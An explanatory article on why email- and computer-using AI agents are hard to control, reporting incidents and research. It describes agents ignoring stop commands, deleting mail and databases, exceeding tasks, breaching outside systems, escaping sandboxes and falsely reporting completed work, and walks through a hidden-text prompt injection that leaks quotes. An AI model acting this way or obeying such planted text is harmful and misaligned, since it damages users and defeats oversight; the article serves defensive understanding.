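# Why AI agents with access to email and computers are hard to control, and what to do before granting access

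## What an AI agent is and what access to email and a computer gives it

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, together with software that runs the model in a loop and lets it take actions such as sending an email, opening a web page or deleting a file. A person has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before it does harm, but an agent acts on its own output. During 2026 agents spread from programmers to the general public. Meta released one called Muse in September, and OpenAI released one called dots three weeks later. Both can use a mailbox, a calendar and a web browser, and can pay for things.

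Agents do not reliably follow instructions. Meta concedes that Muse "will sometimes make mistakes", according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*. An outsider can also misdirect an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in an email, web page or file that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The damage either failure can do depends on what the agent can reach and what safeguards limit it.

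### From "tidy my inbox" to a deleted email

Suppose a user types "tidy my inbox". The model cannot open a mailbox. It takes in text and produces text, and the rest is the job of the harness, the software around the model that feeds it text, carries out its actions and enforces any limits. The sequence runs roughly like this:

1. The harness puts together a text for the model: standing instructions from the vendor, a list of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions and the user's three words.
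2. The model produces a tool call, which is a request for one action. Here it might be a search for all messages older than a year.
3. The harness checks the request and, if no limit forbids it, carries it out through the user's mail service.
4. The search results come back, and the harness adds them to the text.
5. The model runs again on the longer text and produces another tool call, perhaps to archive 400 newsletters, perhaps to delete them.
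6. The loop goes on until the model writes a final reply or the harness halts it.

The user never said whether to archive old mail or move it to the trash. The call the model produces at step 5 determines which happens.

A tool call is only a proposal until the harness acts on it. *Agent loop*, part of the documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines, describes how its harness handles these calls. OpenClaw checks the details of each call against a fixed format before running it. If the model writes out a tool call as text in its answer, the harness does not run it, and the model has to issue the call again through the proper channel. A call cut off by the model's output limit never runs.

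What an agent can do depends only partly on how good its model is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, treats the model, the harness, the environment and the person who delegates the task as one system. Zhu and Cai point out that a model can reason well without having any authority to act, and that a weak model can hold broad credentials.

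At each step, a model can use only its training and what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) gives a window of 1.05 million tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, a model that OpenAI announced in September 2026. A token is a fragment of text, commonly estimated at three quarters of an English word, so the window holds roughly 800,000 words. Ten thousand emails of 200 words each come to two million words, too many to fit at once.

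When space runs out, the harness replaces earlier text with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. OpenClaw can do this automatically, and add-on code can observe it but can't block it. Anything the summary omits is no longer in the model's input, and that can include the user's instructions. Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, had told OpenClaw to wait for her approval, but it started deleting her email without it. She attributed this to compaction dropping her instruction.

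### Keys, memory and add-ons

An agent reaches an outside account such as Gmail through a connector. Setting one up usually takes the user to the account provider's authorization page, which lists the permissions the agent's vendor requests. If the user agrees, the provider issues an access token, a revocable digital key that lets software use the account without knowing its password. Each token has a scope, the set of actions it allows, which might include reading mail but not sending it.

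Some agents let users limit access more precisely than others. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), people choose whether Muse can only read their mail or can also send it. The choice can be less precise with Google apps in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* directs users who have left out some of the requested permissions to go back and select all of them. OpenAI also offers settings for when ChatGPT may read from an account or act in it, but according to its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, these don't change the provider's permissions. A user who tells ChatGPT to ask before sending email may well have already given it the provider's permission to send.

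When an agent signs in to a site through a web browser, the browser stores a cookie, a small file that keeps the session open. That cookie is enough to get into the account without the password or second factor, as Notebookcheck warns in an article on OpenAI's cloud browser. The cookie usually isn't limited to particular actions, so an agent with a signed-in browser can do most of what its user could do on that site.

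An agent with access to a mailbox can read the receipts, medical appointments and password-reset links that arrive there, and permission to send lets it write to anyone in the user's name. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the entrepreneur Chris Franco describes letting Muse and another agent, Grok Bot, go through his Gmail for receipts. In ten minutes, they found a few subscriptions that he was not using. He also accepts that the agents can now see sensitive family matters. With access to a computer, an agent can also reach the files and programs on it and run commands.

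Agent memory is information an agent stores and uses again in later sessions, and it can include what the agent reads during a task. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists content from connected apps such as Gmail among the sources for ChatGPT's memory. Revoking a token stops further reading but does not by itself remove what the agent has already stored. Users of Muse can tell it to forget particular things. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that the owner of a dot can ask it not to use a piece of information but cannot delete a single memory without deleting the whole dot.

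A skill is an add-on, often from a third party, that gives an agent instructions or code for a task. OpenClaw loads skills into the text that the model reads, so whoever writes a skill also writes instructions to the model. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) lists malicious third-party skills among the main dangers, along with memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false notes for the agent to use later.

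### Written rules and enforced limits

A user worried about the inbox might type "never delete anything without asking me". The harness adds this sentence to the context window, where it makes a delete call less likely but not impossible. If the model produces the call anyway, the harness will still carry it out. If the access token allows only reading, however, the mail service will reject the call. The service checks the token and not the conversation, so no text in the context window can change the result, whether the model or an attacker wrote it.

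Code in the harness can enforce a limit too. OpenClaw lets a plugin inspect a tool call before it runs and block it, and no lower-priority plugin can reverse the block. But OpenClaw also relies on written instructions, which the model may ignore. For example, when a tool has failed and no retry has succeeded, the harness may ask the model for a closing message and instruct it to report the failure instead of claiming success. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore wants organizations to use system-level controls, "not just prompt-layer instructions" (instructions in the text that the model reads), to require human approval for payments, deletion of critical data and messages to outsiders.

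It can be hard to tell whether a safeguard in a commercial product is enforced by code or is only an instruction to the model. OpenAI's dots ask before changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software, and users can add their own rules, according to Forlini's *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its December 2 announcement that a dot had become "better at knowing when to follow through and when to check in", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). Code that requires approval for every deletion has no such judgment to improve, so at least some of the checking in seems to depend on the model. The safeguard on payments looks firmer, because the user confirms every purchase that a dot makes through ChatGPT Wallet, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots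 agents* (2026).

Muse mixes the two. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine, and Meta states that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. If the separation between the agents holds, Muse cannot bypass the Sentinel, but the Sentinel is itself an agent and can presumably misjudge a request.

Enforced limits also have weaknesses. A read-only token doesn't stop an agent from copying what it has read into a web form. Software has bugs, and the Singapore agency's list of risks for OpenClaw begins with unpatched vulnerabilities and weak access controls. A limit also works only as long as the agent cannot change it, so restrictions in a settings file that the agent has permission to edit are no stronger than written rules.

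### On the user's machine or the vendor's

OpenClaw, first released in November 2025, is free software that the user installs. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists among its prerequisites a machine that stays on, such as an old desktop or a small rented server, a phone with WhatsApp for talking to the agent, and a key to Anthropic's language models. The conversation records, memory and access tokens are stored on the user's machine. In a setup like this one, the model runs on its vendor's servers, so at each turn of the loop the harness sends the vendor the current text, including any emails in it.

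OpenClaw's users decide which tools the agent has and which limits apply, and they have to keep up with security fixes. Unless the user restricts it, the agent can access everything that the computer account it runs under can access. The Singapore agency therefore advises individuals not to install it on devices that contain sensitive data, and to run it under an account without administrator rights.

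Muse and dots run on the vendor's computers. Meta announced Muse on September 8, 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta modeled it on OpenClaw, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. In Meta's cloud, each Muse has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on another computer and has its own operating system. That machine holds the user's data and the logins for connected services. Meta says Muse can use the logins without seeing them.

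Meta itself has acknowledged that it could technically access these machines, although its policy forbids it, according to a WIRED report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. At the launch, Meta promised a version for later in 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds.

OpenAI launched dots on September 29. Each dot gets its own cloud computer and browser, and with the user's permission it signs in to websites using credentials from 1Password or ChatGPT's built-in password manager. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, a related OpenAI product, has its own cookies and logins, separate from those on the user's device, and keeps running after the user closes their laptop, according to Notebookcheck.

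An agent that runs in the cloud cannot directly access the files on a user's laptop, and the vendor handles updates. But the user cannot switch off the machine it runs on, and depends on controls such as the activity view that OpenAI is adding to dots, where people can see current tasks and stop them. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a home computer can switch the computer off, but the agent can reach personal files stored there, such as family photos. Where the agent runs makes little difference for email, because a token that allows sending works the same from either place and a mistaken message is just as hard to recall.

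### Adoption, and what the agents start on their own

Muse quickly became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, CBS News reported. Meta began the rollout in the US and made the agent free for most uses. The ranking is based on downloads, so it doesn't show how many people let Muse read their email.

On December 2 OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide, and to customers in Europe on its more expensive plans, who had not had access before. Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces. According to Mediasat, OpenAI put ChatGPT's paying users at more than 100 million and its weekly users at more than 1.2 billion. Those totals cover ChatGPT as a whole, so they are a better guide to how many people could have a dot than to how many do.

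OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines, so its users are hard to count. It has inspired variants, including NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw. Grok Bot and Instinct, a startup's assistant, compete with Muse and dots.

The big consumer products can all act without a new request each time. Dots watch connected mail and calendars and flag changes that the user may have missed. Shivam describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a dot saw from the calendar that its user was working through dinner and suggested food deliveries, with prices. If a user has linked a Ticketmaster or OpenTable account, Muse can message them about tickets or a restaurant table and book with one click. Forlini says dots also complete work with whatever apps they have and contact the user only when something needs review.

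Muse still checks before it sends an email or buys anything. OpenAI wrote in December that a dot had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given. Incoming messages can also start work. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, a ChatGPT conversation can receive new posts from a Slack channel the user has asked it to monitor, and continue its work from there. Somebody other than the user may have written the text that starts this work. OpenAI also plans to give every dot its own email address.

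## Why agents do not reliably follow the instructions they are given

An agent can fail to follow its user's instructions even without an attacker. In the best-known example, from February 2026, OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, while she repeatedly told it to stop.

### The Summer Yue incident

For weeks, Yue had used the agent on what she called a toy inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her. Then she tried the same thing on her real inbox. According to her posts about the incident, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she told the agent to check "this inbox too" and suggest what it would archive or delete, and ended with "don't action until I tell you to".

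Her real inbox was much bigger. According to Yue, its size triggered compaction, and the resulting summary omitted her instruction. The agent kept clearing the inbox without applying the condition she had set.

Yue's screenshots show the agent searching the inbox 20 messages at a time, then issuing a command, labeled in a code comment as the "nuclear option", to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on its "keep list". At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. The agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed the processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

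The screenshots support the deletion commands and the ignored messages. The rest, including the weeks of success and the role of compaction, comes only from Yue's account, and she was not sure of the cause. Before the incident, she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings files. When another user suggested that such an instruction was to blame, she replied that maybe she had missed something. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* allowed for the possibility that none of it was real, since she had never tried the word "stop" by itself, which one reply to her post said would have worked. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists an agent that "reportedly" tried to delete emails, based on a single news report.

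The screenshots show that the agent still had a keep list after it stopped following the rule about waiting, so it had access to some of its earlier sorting. This detail fits her explanation. Experiments on compaction have also found that agents retain their earlier work but lose the restrictions on it.

### What compaction leaves out

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each trial was a single session that began with a rule, for instance that email may go only to addresses inside the company. The agent did routine work until the harness compacted the conversation, then received a request that the rule forbade, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the resulting tool call for the forbidden effect, so counting violations did not depend on anyone's judgment. The tests covered nine rules and seven models, with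 27 trials for each model in each condition.

While the full conversation was in the context window, no model broke its rule. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of trials. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. When Chen ran the trials without stating the rule, the models did what it would have forbidden 47% of the time.

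There is fairly strong evidence that the missing rule causes the violations, rather than the length of the conversation, which might also make a model less careful. In 90 trials where the summary still contained the rule, no model broke it. In 315 trials where the rule had dropped out, the models broke it 38% of the time. (Some of these trials included a simulated attack on the conversation.) Chen also tested GLM-5.1 with two versions of the same summary. The model broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary left it out, and in none when it was put back.

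Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for house rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, but by only 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Yue's instruction to wait was a house rule. Archiving and deleting old mail is an ordinary request, so a model that no longer has that instruction has little other reason to wait.

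Where the rule is placed also matters. In a smaller test with three models, Chen put the same rules in different places before compacting. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory. They did not rise when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing text that many harnesses leave untouched during compaction. Most people would naturally type a rule into the chat, which was the least safe of these places.

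A harness can protect a rule by adding it back after every compaction. In the main trials, this kept violations at zero and added about 47 tokens, but Chen also reports conditions in which it fails. The vendor, or whoever runs an open-source agent, would have to make this change to the harness.

Chen deliberately made the summaries short, so the 30% figure is not a forecast for Muse or dots. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule went from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%.

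More realistic studies have found similar results, though. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on programming and research tasks long enough to overflow many models' context windows. In one test, the agents had to rebuild an existing program without using the internet, copying the original or wrapping it in new code. On average, the first summary had already lost about one of these three rules, and the tenth had lost about two.

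This hardly affected the scores of the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to judge. Both performed about as well whether the harness compacted early or late. Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that forgets what it has built can reread its files, but the rules were only in the conversation. A vendor that measures whether tasks get finished could therefore miss the problem.

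They also looked at real sessions between programmers and their agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An earlier test called COMPINT is even closer to Yue's case. Salle and colleagues cite its finding that user constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction only about 17% of the time. COMPINT mostly used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and their context windows were much smaller than the largest now available.

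A bigger window delays compaction, because harnesses usually wait until the window is 90% to 95% full, but the model may still stop following a rule before then. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. Even with a single rule to follow, accuracy dropped by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. The study didn't test email jobs, but an agent's loop also keeps adding turns, so the model has to find the rule in a longer and longer text.

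### Vague requests and wrong recipients

Often there is no clear rule to lose. The user leaves something unsaid, and the model fills it in wrongly.

Shane Mac, chief executive of XMTP Labs, used two Grok Bots, agents made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. One, "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts, and the other, "Chief of Staff", was connected to his company's Slack. According to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, an employee sent him a screenshot of a Slack message listing his checking and savings balances, the costs of a construction project at his house, and his payments for Netflix and car insurance. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, reports that the message was posted under Mac's name. Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, citing the German technology site t3n, says other executives could see it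 for about two hours.

Mac thought he had kept his personal and work agents separate, but *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that they shared one cloud computer. According to Heute, they could also communicate with each other. The finance agent could read the bank accounts but not post to Slack. However, it could pass the figures to the work agent, which had no bank access but could post to Slack, so the read-only limit did not protect the figures.

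Mint and Heute give somewhat different explanations of why the report went to that channel. Mint says the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and quotes Mac as saying it "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". In Heute's version, the finance agent's title, CFO, made the executive channel look like the right place, and Mac says nobody had asked for the post. In both versions, the agents had to work out who the report was for. Mac has since disconnected his personal accounts, and he says the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

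Other users had smaller mishaps. Shalini Dinesh asked Muse to organize her son's birthday party. It handled the release forms, food allergies and goody bags, but it merged two invited children who had the same first name, so only one appeared on the guest list. It also failed to recognize replies like "Oh great, see you there" as a yes, she told Mint. She noticed because she checked the list. Annica Benning's agent, made by the startup Instinct, booked a restaurant for an evening when she already had plans, even though it had access to information about those plans. The restaurant charged $50 a head for no-shows but agreed to waive the fee.

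*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) traces mistakes like these to the way agents work. Its example is the request "Book the Airbnb hotel that Bob recommended in his recent email." The user may know more than one Bob, Bob may have recommended more than one place, and the dates may have changed during the thread. The developers of an ordinary booking service spend weeks finding such cases and testing how the software handles them. An agent puts together a new procedure in seconds and immediately uses it to spend the user's money.

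Mistakes about people are also easy to miss, because most steps in a run are harmless. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

### Going past the limits of the task

An agent can also understand the goal and still do more than the user allowed. Benning had returned a swimsuit and asked her Instinct agent to show her alternatives. The agent chose one and sent her a link to approve the purchase. She says she never approved it but received a confirmation anyway. According to her, the approval link applied only to credit cards, and the agent had paid with store credit.

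A model can break a written rule that is still available to it. ICAEW, the British accountancy body, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude, deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, and the founder, Jeremy Crane, could only watch. When he asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a system rule against running destructive commands that the user had not requested, and wrote that it had "violated every principle" it had been given. The agent wrote this after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. But it does suggest that the rule was still available to the model, whereas Yue believes hers had disappeared.

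In other cases, the agent got around an obstacle in a way nobody had authorized. DoControl's *The Rogue Personal Assistant* (2026) relays an ABC News (Australia) report about an assistant that bypassed a gym website's security to get a place in a fully booked session. This second-hand account gives few details.

A better-documented example comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study in which twenty researchers interacted for two weeks with OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted use of the command line. One agent was asked to keep a secret that was in an email. It had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client. This left it without email, and it had not reliably checked that the secret was gone.

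The most serious examples come from AI companies' own security tests. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. OpenAI has also disclosed incidents, according to *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026). Tangermann reports that during cybersecurity tests, agents at both OpenAI and Meta escaped from their sandboxes, the enclosed environments meant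 to contain them.

These incidents occurred in tests of hacking ability rather than mail tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often Muse or a dot will exceed a request to sort receipts. They are relevant because of how the models handled evidence that their assumptions were wrong. An agent can encounter such evidence in everyday work too, for example when a supposedly abandoned folder contains a message from this morning, and can do damage if it continues regardless.

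### Reports that do not match what happened

Users usually learn what an agent has done from the agent's own report. Shapira and colleagues describe several cases in which agents reported a task as complete when it was not. Some said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. A user who received such a report would have no reason to check, and might act on it, for instance by giving someone else access to the folder that held the information.

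*Agents of Chaos* cannot show how common this is, because the researchers were trying to make the agents fail and chose eleven cases to write up. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and the researchers described configuring them as messy. The agents rarely took the initiative, and mostly went back to their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. But they could not reliably recognize when a task was beyond them and hand it back.

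An agent's promises are no more dependable than its reports. After deleting Yue's email, OpenClaw told her that it had written a hard rule into its memory to show her a plan and get explicit approval before doing anything. "It won't happen again," it added, according to Windows Central. But in Chen's tests, compaction affected rules held in memory almost as badly as rules typed by the user.

### How small error rates add up

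A request that worked yesterday may also fail today. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on every task in two sets. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used the 26 tasks whose answer keys others had verified.

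The researchers calculated consistency from s, the share of runs in which a model succeeds at a task. The score is (2s − 1)², which is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. A model that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. All the models scored low, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses words wherever the model allowed it. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also affected the results, for some models much more than for others.

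This makes it natural to treat rule-following as probabilistic. Suppose an agent keeps a rule with probability p each time it acts. If the actions are independent, the agent keeps the rule through n actions with probability pⁿ and breaks it at least once with probability 1 − pⁿ. The table gives the chance of at least one breach for three values of p.

| Rule kept per action | 50 actions | 200 actions | 1,000 actions |
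|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 39% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

An agent that handles 99% of emails correctly will probably make at least one mistake in an inbox of 200. To keep the chance of any mistake below 5%, it would have to handle about 99.975% of emails correctly, which is one error in 4,000. Benning told Mint that her agent functions perfectly 90% of the time, referring to whole errands rather than single actions. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in ten errands is about 65%.

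An agent that runs into difficulty takes more actions, and each one is another chance to break a rule. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

The formula is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, reports that agents that go wrong early in a long run usually can't detect and undo the error, so it affects everything they do afterwards. Compaction has the same effect when it removes an instruction from the context window. The agent may rarely have broken the instruction before then, but every later action is at risk of breaking it.

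The same average error rate can look very different to users, depending on whether the errors are independent or concentrated in a few runs. Take an agent that wrongly deletes 1% of emails on average, working through inboxes of 200. If its errors are independent, 87% of runs will contain at least one, and the average run will contain two. Now suppose it makes no mistakes in 98 of 100 runs, but in the other two it stops following its instructions at the start and wrongly deletes half the inbox. The average is still 1%, but most users would see run after run without an error, and a few would lose 100 emails at once.

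Yue's experience looks much more like the second pattern. If her toy inbox never filled the context window, no number of successful weeks could have revealed a failure that depended on compaction. She later called her confidence a "rookie mistake".

### Whether newer models do better

Vendors say that their agents are improving. In December, for example, OpenAI said that dots had become better at knowing when to check in. Independent evidence supports part of this. In the airline tests, Rabanser and colleagues checked whether models made unauthorized changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of a policy. The most recent models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and most of their breaches were of low or moderate severity. The most common breach for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

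Overall reliability improved much less. Over 24 months of new releases, the combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that more capable models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem.

The agents also rated their own confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings match their overall success rates better than earlier models' ratings did. But on GAIA, the ratings are not noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures, and for some of the newest models they are worse. An agent's stated confidence is therefore a weak check on open-ended work.

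The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, and it used a language model to judge rule violations. Turning off randomness in the models' output may have made them look more consistent than they are in normal use. But OpenAI has since released models newer than GPT-5.5, the latest OpenAI model tested, and they may follow instructions more reliably.

A better model does not necessarily fix the loss of rules in compaction, either, because a different model may write the summaries. Chen swapped summaries between models and found that GLM-5.1 broke house rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A vendor that uses a cheaper model to write the summaries could lose much of the benefit of a more careful agent.

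People also give better models longer jobs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the length of task models can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would take, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. This shows that models are becoming more capable, but a 50% success rate is far too low for software with access to someone's email. Even at 99.9% reliability per action, giving an agent 1,000 emails to handle instead of 200 raises the chance of at least one breach of its instructions from 18% to 63%.

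## How an email or web page can give an agent new orders

Nobody attacked Summer Yue's agent, but an outsider can easily try to make an agent misbehave by writing something it will read. This is called prompt injection, and it doesn't require a password or a break-in.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", has complained that people now confuse it with jailbreaking, in which users try to talk a chatbot out of its own rules. Prompt injection harms the user, but Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that people who confuse the two may dismiss it as only an embarrassment for the vendor.

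### One email, from arrival to leak

Suppose a woman is organizing an office party and has asked three caterers for quotes. She tells her agent to go through her new mail and answer anything routine. The agent can search and read her mailbox and send replies.

One of the caterers writes to ask how many guests to expect. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, is an instruction for any AI assistant that handles the mail to look up what the other caterers charge and include the figures in its reply. The woman would not see this text if she opened the email, but the model receives it because the harness typically passes on an email's words without their color.

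The harness adds the message to the context window, after the vendor's standing instructions and the woman's request. If the model takes the hidden paragraph as part of the job, it produces a tool call to search the mailbox for catering quotes. The access token allows searches, so the harness runs the call and returns two competing quotes. The model then writes a friendly reply that gives the number of guests and both prices, and calls the tool for sending mail, which the token also allows. Afterwards the agent accurately reports that it has answered four routine messages.

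The agent used only the access the woman had given it, and the software did not malfunction. A legitimate task might also require the agent to search for old quotes and send a reply. Here the woman loses some bargaining power, but an attacker can get more valuable things the same way. In Willison's example, someone sends a message asking the assistant to forward password-reset emails to them and then delete those emails.

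### Why the model can take the email for an instruction

Websites once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection after the language of database commands. Many sites built these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor could type part of a command in the name box and make the database run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text, however it is worded.

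In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, explains why this remedy is not available for language models. A database carries out commands in one process and stores data in another, but a model has only one process, which predicts the next token from all the text so far. The vendor's rules, the woman's request and the caterer's email all enter it as tokens in a single sequence.

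A harness can mark the email as outside material, with tags, for example, and a vendor can train the model to give marked text less authority. David C considers both useful. But the marks are part of the input, and training gives the model only a tendency to heed them, so an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it.

A vendor also can't just train the model to ignore every request in an email. The caterer's question about the number of guests is a request from a stranger, and the woman wants the agent to act on it. The agent has to follow one sentence of the message and disregard another, depending on whether she would approve of each. A careful human assistant would immediately tell them apart. The model often does too, but nothing outside the model guarantees that it will.

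David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with less authority can trick into using its authority on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An injection does damage only if the agent can do something that the attacker wants. For data theft, Willison names three conditions, which he calls the lethal trifecta:

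- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

Giving an agent permission to read and send email is enough to meet all three conditions. Old messages contain private data, new messages can come from anyone, and the agent can send the data out by email.

Removing an agent's permission to send messages may not stop it from leaking secrets, because data can leave in many other ways. If the agent can open web addresses, it can include a secret in the address it requests, and whoever runs that site will see the full address. Loading an image from the attacker's site can leak a secret in the same way. So can a link that the agent shows to the user, if the user clicks on it.

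Splitting the three conditions among several agents doesn't help either if the agents can pass text to one another, as Shane Mac's two Grok Bots did with his bank balances.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
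- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes things or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

The two lists differ mainly in their last item. An agent that can read and delete mail but has no way to send anything out doesn't meet Willison's third condition, so an attacker can't use it to steal the woman's mail. But a stranger's email could still get it to delete that mail. Meta's property C includes changing things, so under the Rule of Two this agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta's list is the better checklist for anyone worried about losing data as well as leaking it.

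Meta applies its rule to an imaginary email agent and finds three ways to stop a spam message from making the agent send out the inbox's contents. The agent could read only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends. It could work without access to real private data, as in a test environment. Or it could send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The first option would keep the agent from reading the caterer's email, and it fails if an attacker takes over a friend's account. The second is no use to someone who wants help with a real mailbox. That leaves the third, and Meta warns that people may blindly approve requests to send.

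Meta allows an agent to switch to a different pair of properties if it starts a new session with an empty context window. Memory poisoning weakens this protection because a note planted in the agent's memory can return in a later session that was supposed to be free of untrusted text.

By this standard, Meta's own product, Muse, needs supervision whenever a user lets it send email, because it then has all three properties. Muse does check with the user before it sends an email. In 2025 Meta said it would research whether an oversight agent could take over some approvals from people, and Muse's second agent, the Sentinel, resembles that idea. But an overseer that reads the attacker's text can be tricked in the same way.

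### What attackers have tried so far

Researchers have repeatedly shown that these attacks work on real products. By June 2025, Willison had listed more than a dozen affected products, including ChatGPT, Slack, Google's NotebookLM and Anthropic's Claude app. One of the best-known flaws was EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) notes that an attacker could use it to extract data without the victim doing anything.

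*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that it was less clear how often criminals tried this. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injections on the public web, using Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers first looked for typical phrases, then had the Gemini model judge whether the text was out of place on its page, and finally checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

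Many of the genuine injections were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. Some website owners wanted to keep agents away, and one lured them to a page that never finished loading. Google found few attempts to steal data, and they were crude. Several pages contained commands to delete all files on the reader's computer, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to succeed. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

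The security company Forcepoint reported ten live injections the same week. According to Particle News, one was meant to trigger a $5,000 PayPal transfer and another to obtain a secret access key. The attackers had hidden the text in one-pixel type, in nearly transparent letters and in parts of the page that browsers don't display.

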